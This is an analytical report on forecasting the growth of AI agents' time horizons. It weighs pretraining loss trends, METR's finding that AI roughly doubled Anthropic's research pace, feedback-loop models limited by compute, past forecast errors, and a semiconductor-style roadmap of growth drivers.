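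### Why the loss began to fall faster

A forum user, gw (2026), proposed roughly this within days in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that publicly known events explain most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. About five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, while outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. This would have left OpenAI time to fix its pretraining, apply its accumulated research and use its spare compute for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

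If gw is right, the fall is a burst. OpenAI can use up a backlog only once, and its length depends on how fast loss would have fallen without the delay. Call that underlying pace $u$. If OpenAI fell behind it for two years and has been catching up since February 2026, the number of years it needs to catch up is

$$T = \frac{2\,(u - 0.022)}{0.156 - u}$$

The backlog would have run out in about August 2026 if $u$ were 0.05 a year, and would last until about August 2027 if $u$ were 0.08. The fitted line falls by about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026, an average of just under 0.05 a year, which supports a value of $u$ at or below the low end of this range.

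Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same mechanism in another setting. If a limit stopped companies from training better base models, they would accumulate methods they had discovered but could not use. A company that later broke the limit could improve very quickly until it was close to the original trend. Growth during the catch-up would be of little use for predicting growth afterwards.

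AI's help with research would instead produce a sustained fall, because better agents would find better training methods, which would produce still better agents. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly discovered by AI. But the faster fall began rather early for this explanation. If pretraining takes three or four months and is followed by RL and testing, a model released in February or March 2026 must have started training by about autumn 2025, when the longest measured time horizons were only a few hours. AI agents could have contributed more to GPT-6.2 than to the models at the start of the faster fall.

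OpenAI may also have simply trained larger models. It had done so before, in early 2025, with GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, but it then returned to base models with a higher loss. Since the chart shows models by date, its shape depends partly on which sizes of model OpenAI chose to release and when.

Ord, by contrast, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* describes this as unlikely but possible.

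The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What the loss should do next | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed research and unused compute | Fall fast until the backlog runs out, then slow down | Little or no bend at developers without a backlog |
| AI-assisted research | Keep falling at the new pace or faster | Each loss takes much less compute to reach, at every developer with strong agents |
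| Larger models | Fall only as fast as training runs grow | Loss stays on the old curve when plotted against training compute |
| Artefact of the measurement | Differ from one test set to another | The bend disappears on other text, with loss measured per character |

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in response to OpenAI's (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

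This is mild evidence for gw's explanation of OpenAI's sharp bend, since the company with the longer stagnation had the larger acceleration. It is also mild evidence that something else was happening, because a backlog at OpenAI can't explain Anthropic's acceleration. The acceleration is less likely to be purely an artefact now that a second company's data also suggest one, although both companies could have shifted their training towards the kind of content in their test sets. Neither curve shows how much compute each model used, so larger training runs remain a possible cause at both companies.

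### No matching break in the capability indices

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold change in how fast prediction improves should also show up in measures of capability. METR found no break in trend at that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or the METR Capability Index (MCI).

In a research note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggested a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer or check their work. A model can therefore improve on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. According to METR, the balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so the indices reflect the two abilities together and may rise steadily while the balance shifts.

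METR's hypothesis requires gains from better use of tokens to have slowed at about the time when pretraining sped up. Suppose an index rises by a steady 15 points a year, and equal falls in loss always add equal numbers of points. If falling loss added one point a year before 2026, it would now add seven, so the contribution of everything else must have dropped from 14 points to eight. Falling loss cannot have added much more than two points a year before 2026, because seven times that is nearly the whole 15. Such a slowdown could happen if OpenAI moved staff and compute from RL to pretraining, but otherwise it would be quite a coincidence.

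METR could test the hypothesis by limiting OpenAI's models to very short outputs and scoring them. If it is right, the break of early 2026 should appear when the models have to answer at once and disappear when there is no limit on tokens. The note presents the idea only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

A simpler possibility is that OpenAI's new base models have not yet had as much RL as the older ones, in which case the gain would appear in later releases. Another is that an index of the best models from all developers may hide a change at one of them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the forum user nostalgebraist looks at each developer's Epoch Capabilities Index scores separately. OpenAI's scores began to rise roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company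 sped up only once, and the leading model came first from OpenAI and then from Anthropic.

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the effect of large-scale reasoning RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR, by contrast, attributes most of it to AI's help with research, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. Loss data could help to decide between them. Kaplan writes that large-scale RL greatly raised capabilities while leaving loss almost unchanged. If RL caused Anthropic's acceleration, its loss should have continued on its old path. If AI agents were improving research in general, pretraining should have sped up too. The slight bend in Anthropic's curve leans towards the second outcome, but it is too unclear to settle the matter, and larger training runs could also have produced it.

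### From loss to time horizons

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizons of OpenAI's models grew from minutes to hours, while their pretraining loss barely changed. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, midway through this period. Someone forecasting horizons from OpenAI's pretraining loss would have predicted almost no progress during some of the fastest growth on record.

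Ivanov's analysis of open models is more favourable. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrects for differences between tokenizers. A simple equation based on release date and the base model's loss explains 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss, and lower loss accompanied the rest.

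Assuming the same shares apply to the time horizon at the frontier, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 6.9 months if loss stopped falling (4.8 to 10.3 months across Ivanov's interval). If loss went back to falling at a seventh of its current pace, the doubling time would be about 6.1 months.

Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models, and OpenAI's record suggests that it might not. Before 2026, other drivers, above all RL, sustained fast growth at OpenAI without gains from pretraining. If pretraining progress slowed again, the horizon's growth would fall much more if RL gains had also become harder to achieve.

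Better base models may also make later RL more productive. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model gained more from the same RL method. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce superhuman AI researchers. If RL depends on base model quality, the fall in loss during 2026 should lengthen horizons in 2027, even if loss stops falling. A developer could measure the effect now by giving the base models of GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 the same RL training and comparing the resulting agents on long tasks.

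## AI's contribution to AI research

Companies that build AI agents also use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. As agents' time horizons grow, researchers can hand over larger pieces of this work, which may make later agents improve faster. Most other drivers lack this direct feedback, since a longer horizon does not by itself produce more chips. The most detailed evidence so far that AI's help has changed the pace of progress comes from an investigation inside Anthropic, which METR published in November 2026.

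### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR carried out the investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

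METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
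| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the earlier pace. But some choices of method remove nearly all of the acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

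Time horizons do not show a speed-up of this size. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. If horizon growth had sped up as much as AECI growth, the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for models released since 2023 would have fallen to about 69 days. The current estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and the 3.6-month figure covers the best models from any developer, not just Anthropic's.

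### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

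The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of the research. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 without it. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

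Some Anthropic staff give other causes for the acceleration. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. METR's statement about training compute also does not rule out Tadepalli's objection that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

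Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's experts saw far more than anyone else outside the company, so their guess deserves weight as expert opinion, but it is not a measurement.

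Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

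### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's scores may instead have risen in a single jump because of one unusually large model, Claude Mythos Preview. Such a jump can look like faster growth. If an index rose steadily by 15 points a year, apart from one jump of 10 points halfway through a year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 30 points. The pace would seem to have doubled, even though growth before and after the jump was unchanged.

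If the jump was all that happened, later models should improve at the old pace. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos with little other change. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which kept rising too fast for a jump alone to explain. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's finding on training compute is another argument against the jump, though it depends on what METR compared. Compute could have grown no faster than before on average and still have risen sharply for one model. Outsiders guess that Mythos took about $10^{27}$ FLOP to train, which is close to the industry's long-run trend for the largest training runs but may be above Anthropic's own trend.

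dprkay proposes a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, or 1.69 times if the faster growth began ten weeks after the first version of Mythos. This fits the scores quite well. It does raise a puzzle about timing, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their improvements need more time to reach the next one. If growth sped up as soon as Mythos appeared, the help probably came from its predecessors.

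The choice between METR's reading and dprkay's makes little difference to a one-year forecast. The old pace was 15 points a year, so growth at 1.9 times that pace adds 28.5 points and growth at 1.63 times adds 24.5, a gap of about three months of progress at the old pace. The choice matters more for explaining the past year, since Anthropic cannot repeat the jump unless it makes another unusual increase in model size.

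### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. They must now be improving three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives a wider range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

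Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ matter equally, so that research effort $R$ is

$$R = L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

If experimental compute stays on its previous trend, doubling research effort takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the uplift today at about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This figure is very sensitive to the weights given to labour and experimental compute. If compute had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, tripling the effort would take 27 times as much labour.

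Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that the results showed little, because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds them up.

### What OpenAI and Google report

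OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the 3.1 figure counts the time agents spend running, in eight-hour blocks, whether or not they produce anything useful. They often don't, since OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's research moves three times as fast. OpenAI also reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments,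 but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

When other work is the bottleneck, a large rise in code output can overstate the gain in research, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa. If coding took half of researchers' time and every project still needed the same amount of thinking, instant coding would let them finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. If a company's code output more than doubles, its researchers must be using code differently. They may be testing ideas that they would once have settled by argument, or writing code that hardly matters.

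The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and greater organisational investment.

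About a month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he attributed Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In August, SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

Both accounts can be true if AI's help grew quickly in the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu counted any use of AI in development as self-improvement. The report is better evidence for the period up to October, because it draws on measurements of code changes and capability. It also limits how far anyone can generalise from Anthropic, since a company can let AI write most of its code and still see no change in how fast its models improve.

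### What agents contribute to a public contest

Anyone can inspect the evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest on which METR tested agents' expenditure horizons. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and made training 31 times as fast. METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were and where those ideas came from.

Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent together with a person. Research teams had built these specialised agents for this kind of work. The agents made memory access more efficient, merged separate steps of a calculation and adjusted the training schedule. METR judged none of their ideas deep. One agent, Station, also noticed that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed.

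Shallow ideas and moderately original ones together made training about 21 times as fast, which is almost 90% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. One contributor sped up training by 30% mostly by switching to a newly released software library. Agents that only tune settings and apply known methods could therefore speed up a large part of this work.

AI agents might help less once the known methods run out. Ideas taken directly from published papers and libraries supplied more than half of the total gain on the same scale, and many of them came early, while contestants were catching up with existing research. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of later records. In METR's later tests, newer models mostly adjusted settings, even with budgets of up to $10,000, which suggests that agents had not yet made the same shift from applying ideas to inventing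 them.

The contest is limited evidence about AI companies. Four records are too few for a comparison, and they look much like recent records set by people alone. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them or how closely people guided the agents. Training a small model on eight chips also differs from frontier research, though some ideas carry over. Developers later used Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, to train large models such as Kimi K2. The records also end about halfway through the year in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic.

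### The feedback loop

Davidson divides the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three stages. First, more capable models give a developer more research labour. Second, this labour raises the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. Third, the added effort produces more capable models.

With a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up only if each gain in capability adds more effort than the next gain requires. In a simple version, the time $T$ for each step in capability changes as

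$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{\text{growth in the effort needed}}{\text{growth in the effort available}}$$

If the next step takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last one and the developer has twice as much effort available, the step takes three-quarters as long. If the available effort grows by only a fifth, the step takes 25% longer.

METR's findings are most informative about the first stage. Index scores at Anthropic rose as much in about a year as they used to in two, and research labour seems to have grown far more than Davidson would have expected from such a rise. Davidson also thinks the third stage is a little stronger than before, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 came from progress getting easier rather than from extra effort. Davidson has learned least about the second stage, where a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration even if the other two stages worked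 well.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Let each step double the efficiency of algorithms and quadruple the available research labour, and let each step take 1.5 times as much effort as the one before. The first step takes six months, and experimental compute stays fixed. In the flexible case, effort grows with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation, because better researchers can get more out of each experiment. In the capped case, a fifth of the original project time goes to experiments that no amount of labour can shorten:

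$$R_{\text{flexible}} = \sqrt{L} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{capped}} = \frac{1}{0.8/L + 0.2}$$

| Step | Research labour | Effort, flexible | Effort, capped | Months, flexible | Months, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 256 | 16 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 32 | 5 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

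In the flexible case, each step takes less time than the one before. In the capped case, progress at first speeds up even faster than in the flexible case, then slows until a step takes longer than it did before AI helped. By then the developer has a thousand times its original research labour, but most of it is idle while experiments run.

The flexible and capped cases are hard to tell apart at the stage Anthropic seems to have reached. With ten times the original labour, effort would be 3.2 times its starting level in the flexible case and 3.6 times in the capped one, so the acceleration METR measured is compatible with either. Davidson also thinks compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

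Developers keep adding chips, which raises the cap. If compute for experiments quadrupled, the experiments in the example could take a quarter of the time, and effort could reach 20 times its starting level instead of five. But a developer near the cap can speed up only as fast as it adds compute, so the slower compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues modelled would slow it down even with abundant AI labour. Algorithms that work only in larger training runs would lower the cap.

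### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The statement is useful evidence about the near future because METR had figures on compute and interviewed researchers who wait in a queue for chips. These researchers notice a shortage before it affects the scores of finished models. Anthropic is also adding compute quickly. With a fixed number of chips, the capped developer in the example would begin to slow down within months of reaching 16 times its original labour, but compute that grows fourfold a year could delay the slowdown beyond METR's 12 months.

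It is much weaker evidence about what happens after that, because a bottleneck may not appear until everything else has become faster. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This work may take up little of a project's time today, but it would take up a large share if agents did the rest in a tenth of the time.

AI labour itself also uses compute. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that researchers at the 90th percentile of token use were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days that is about $1.9 million a year, or $190,000 if OpenAI's own costs are a tenth of market prices. Three more doublings would raise OpenAI's own cost, on that assumption, to about $1.5 million a year per researcher. Agents would then compete with experiments and training runs for chips,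 unless OpenAI found ways to do the same work with fewer tokens.

### Why past growth is a poor guide

Most measurements of the time horizon come from years when agents could do little research. A trend line through them mainly describes progress by human researchers with growing amounts of compute, and contains almost no information about how much AI now speeds up AI progress. Even people who follow the subject closely misjudged this effect. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose forecasts are often cited in the field, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

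Task length could grow much faster than the trend line. If better agents keep adding more effort than the next improvement requires, the doubling time shortens with every generation of models. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson agrees that the evidence points towards accelerating progress, but does not find it overwhelming and thinks progress still might not accelerate.

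Growth could also fall below the trend line, even if AI never becomes less helpful. A constant tenfold uplift from AI would speed up progress only temporarily, because the remaining ideas get harder to find and effort has to keep rising. Under Cotra's formula, a developer that doubles its staff and quadruples its experimental compute every year increases its research effort by 1.5 doublings a year. To keep its algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast in the long run, it would need 3.75 doublings a year. With the same growth in compute, its research labour would have to grow about 45-fold every year instead of twofold, and almost all of that growth would have to come from AI.

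The horizon a year from now could therefore vary widely. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 270 hours if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. If compounding research halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the horizon would reach about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time human work. If AI's help stopped growing and the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would reach about 90 hours, a little over two working weeks.

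## Telling a sustained trend from a burst, and what a roadmap would have to state

Curves that lead to very different horizons can look almost the same for years, so the simplest check for a coming slowdown, whether the horizon's curve has begun to bend, may give a late warning. Forecasters who want an earlier one need figures on the drivers of growth, with dates and limits, much like those the chip industry used to publish about its exponential trend.

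### Curves that part late

An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. METR didn't use a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling, because it had seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

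If $h$ is the horizon, $K$ the ceiling and $d_0$ the doubling time when the horizon is far below the ceiling, then the doubling time $d$ at any moment on a logistic curve is

$$d = \frac{d_0}{1 - h/K}$$

With a $d_0$ of 3.6 months, the doubling time lengthens like this:

| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 7.2 months |
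| 90% | 36 months |

If the ceiling is 270 hours, ten times the horizon that METR reported in November 2026, the doubling time would now be 4.0 months instead of 3.6. Nobody could detect that difference, because METR's estimate of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023 had an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months, which includes every doubling time in the table for horizons up to a quarter of the ceiling. After one year, the horizon would be about 143 hours on the logistic curve and 272 on the exponential. After two years, it would be 248 hours and about 2,740.

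In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, so they thought a plateau might be near.

The leading models at that time had horizons of one and a half to two hours, which puts the fitted ceiling at about three to four hours. The paper came out in February 2026, but METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December 2025. The fit missed partly because it minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the horizon's logarithm. With squared errors in the horizon, a 10% error for GPT-5 (14 minutes) counts about 12 times as much as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon completely, so the last few models determine nearly the whole curve. Ge and colleagues present the curve as evidence that exponential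 forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast.

Its other model is more useful for thinking about drivers. It splits the horizon into base ability $b$, which comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't involve reasoning, and reasoning ability $r$:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

Both abilities follow S-shaped curves, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. In the best fit, base ability passed its halfway point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. An S-curve can at most double after its halfway point, so on this model the horizon would grow less than fourfold after June 2026 unless developers found a new technology.

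This prediction is easier to test than one about a distant ceiling. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could then measure. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 64 hours, four times that length, in about April 2027. The model would then need later dates or a third technology.

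Ge and colleagues also prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. Each curve's contribution to the growth rate shrinks to zero as it approaches its ceiling. If three equal technologies each add one doubling a year, the horizon doubles three times a year at first, then twice, then once as they level off one by one. Growth stays steady only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones level off. On this view, a sustained trend is a series of bursts, each from a different driver. Anyone who extends METR's line assumes that developers will find the next technology in time.

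A bend in the trend could also come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show, for each task length, how difficult the tasks are for AI systems, especially when evaluators add longer tasks. Without such a plot, a forecaster could see a bend caused by unusually hard week-long tasks and conclude that something driving the growth was failing.

### How past forecasts did

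Published forecasts are a harder test of a curve than past data, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon that reached four hours by the end of 2025. That August, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, and a commenter called it strong evidence against the curve.

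The commenter was right about that number, but other forecasts have missed in the opposite direction:

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, for the end of 2025 (80% success) | 4 hours | A little over 1 hour, February 2026 | Almost 2 doublings too high |
| Jump from RL that Greenblatt thought possible by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
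| Seven-month trend from March 2025, for November 2026 | 7 hours | 27 hours, new tasks | 1.9 doublings too low |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November, new tasks | 0.2 doublings too low |
| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | 27 hours in November, new tasks | At least 1.9 doublings too high |

Apart from Cotra's January median, all of these forecasts were off by nearly two doublings, or about seven months of growth at the recent pace. Five well-known forecasts are not a representative sample, but errors of this size are probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrow bands around a fitted line.

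A scenario can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's pace doubled several months earlier than *AI 2027* projected, although the horizon had fallen behind the scenario's curve.

Cotra's two forecasts show how hard it has become to score predictions of the horizon. In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours at the end of the year and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. A single result inside that range is only weak evidence that the forecast was well calibrated. Cotra revised the forecast in March after looking at Claude Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra then guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by December on tasks like those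 in METR's suite, and doubted that METR could make enough such tasks to measure it.

METR's November figure comes from harder tasks, so it does not show that the March forecast was wrong. If we compare growth rates instead of levels, the evidence is closer to the March forecast than to the January median. Measured from five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the January median implied a doubling time of about 5.8 months, and the March forecast implied 3.0 months or less. Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, although their trend may include models from before 2026.

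METR could make the forecasts easier to score by running older models on the new tasks. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the new tasks too, the two suites would be comparable, and the March forecast would be far too high. If its horizon were only about three hours, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to roughly 100 hours on the old ones. METR would need to test several older models, because when it enlarged its suite in January, some horizons rose and others fell.

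Even a good measurement may not settle a forecast for horizons of several weeks, because very long tasks may not be long in the same sense as short ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide up a month-long software project. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of any size. The horizon would then rise sharply even though no driver had grown faster. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. A forecast of a one-year horizon should therefore state whether it means a year for one person or for a team.

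### The chip industry's roadmaps

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend called Moore's law. From the early 1990s, chip-makers worked together on roadmaps rather than simply extrapolating the trend. They began in the United States and expanded worldwide in the late 1990s with the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which ran until 2016. Each edition looked about 15 years ahead and listed what factories would need by each target date, such as the ability to print lines of a certain width.

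The colour of each cell showed how close the industry was to meeting the requirement. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it. Yellow meant that they knew of a solution but had not made it ready for production. Red meant that nobody knew of one that factories could use. Engineers called the point where most cells turned red the "red brick wall". It was often only a few years away, but research kept pushing it back. A red cell therefore meant that the industry needed to find a solution by a certain date, not that it expected progress to stop.

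The roadmaps were sometimes badly wrong about individual drivers. Editions from the early 2000s projected clock speeds of more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but heat kept most processors at around 4 gigahertz or below. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. The trend in transistor counts therefore showed no break, although programs that could use only one core gained much less from each new generation. Similarly, one driver of the time horizon could stop growing without visibly bending the trend if another grew fast enough to replace it.

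Chip-makers had a practical reason to plan together, because they bought equipment from the same suppliers, who needed to know years ahead what to build. Their schedule became a shared target that helped bring about the progress it described. AI developers have no such schedule for agents, and they keep secret most of the figures needed to write one.

### A roadmap for agents

An equivalent for agents would list each driver's current rate and limit, an indicator that moves before the horizon does, and an observation that would show its contribution to be a burst. Most of the rates below are rough estimates:

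| Driver | Current rate | Limit | Leading indicator | Sign of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year at leading developers | Supply of new chips, growing 2.5 times a year; spending near $1 trillion a year | Chip orders and power for data centres under construction | Developers' compute growth falls towards 2.5 times a year, and horizon growth slows with it |
| Reinforcement learning | More than 10 times per generation in early reasoning models; current rate secret | Share of the training budget; supply of tasks and accurate graders | RL's share of training compute | RL's share levels off, and new models gain less over their base models |
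| Run-time spending | Steady at about 3% of human cost up to early 2026 | Cost of a person, about 2 to 2.5 doublings away | Cost per success as a share of human cost | Horizon at a fixed share of human cost grows more slowly than the headline figure |
| Algorithms and data | About 10 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 50 | Backlog of unused research; unpredictable part of text | Pretraining loss at a given amount of compute | OpenAI's loss falls by 0.05 a year or less, instead of 0.156 |
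| AI's help with research | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | Compute for experiments; human judgment | Queues for chips; researchers' speed on a fixed task | Researchers keep getting faster, but algorithms stop improving faster |

Compute limits three of these drivers: training, RL and AI's help with research. They could therefore slow down together, and a forecaster who treated their limits as independent would underestimate the chance of a sharp slowdown.

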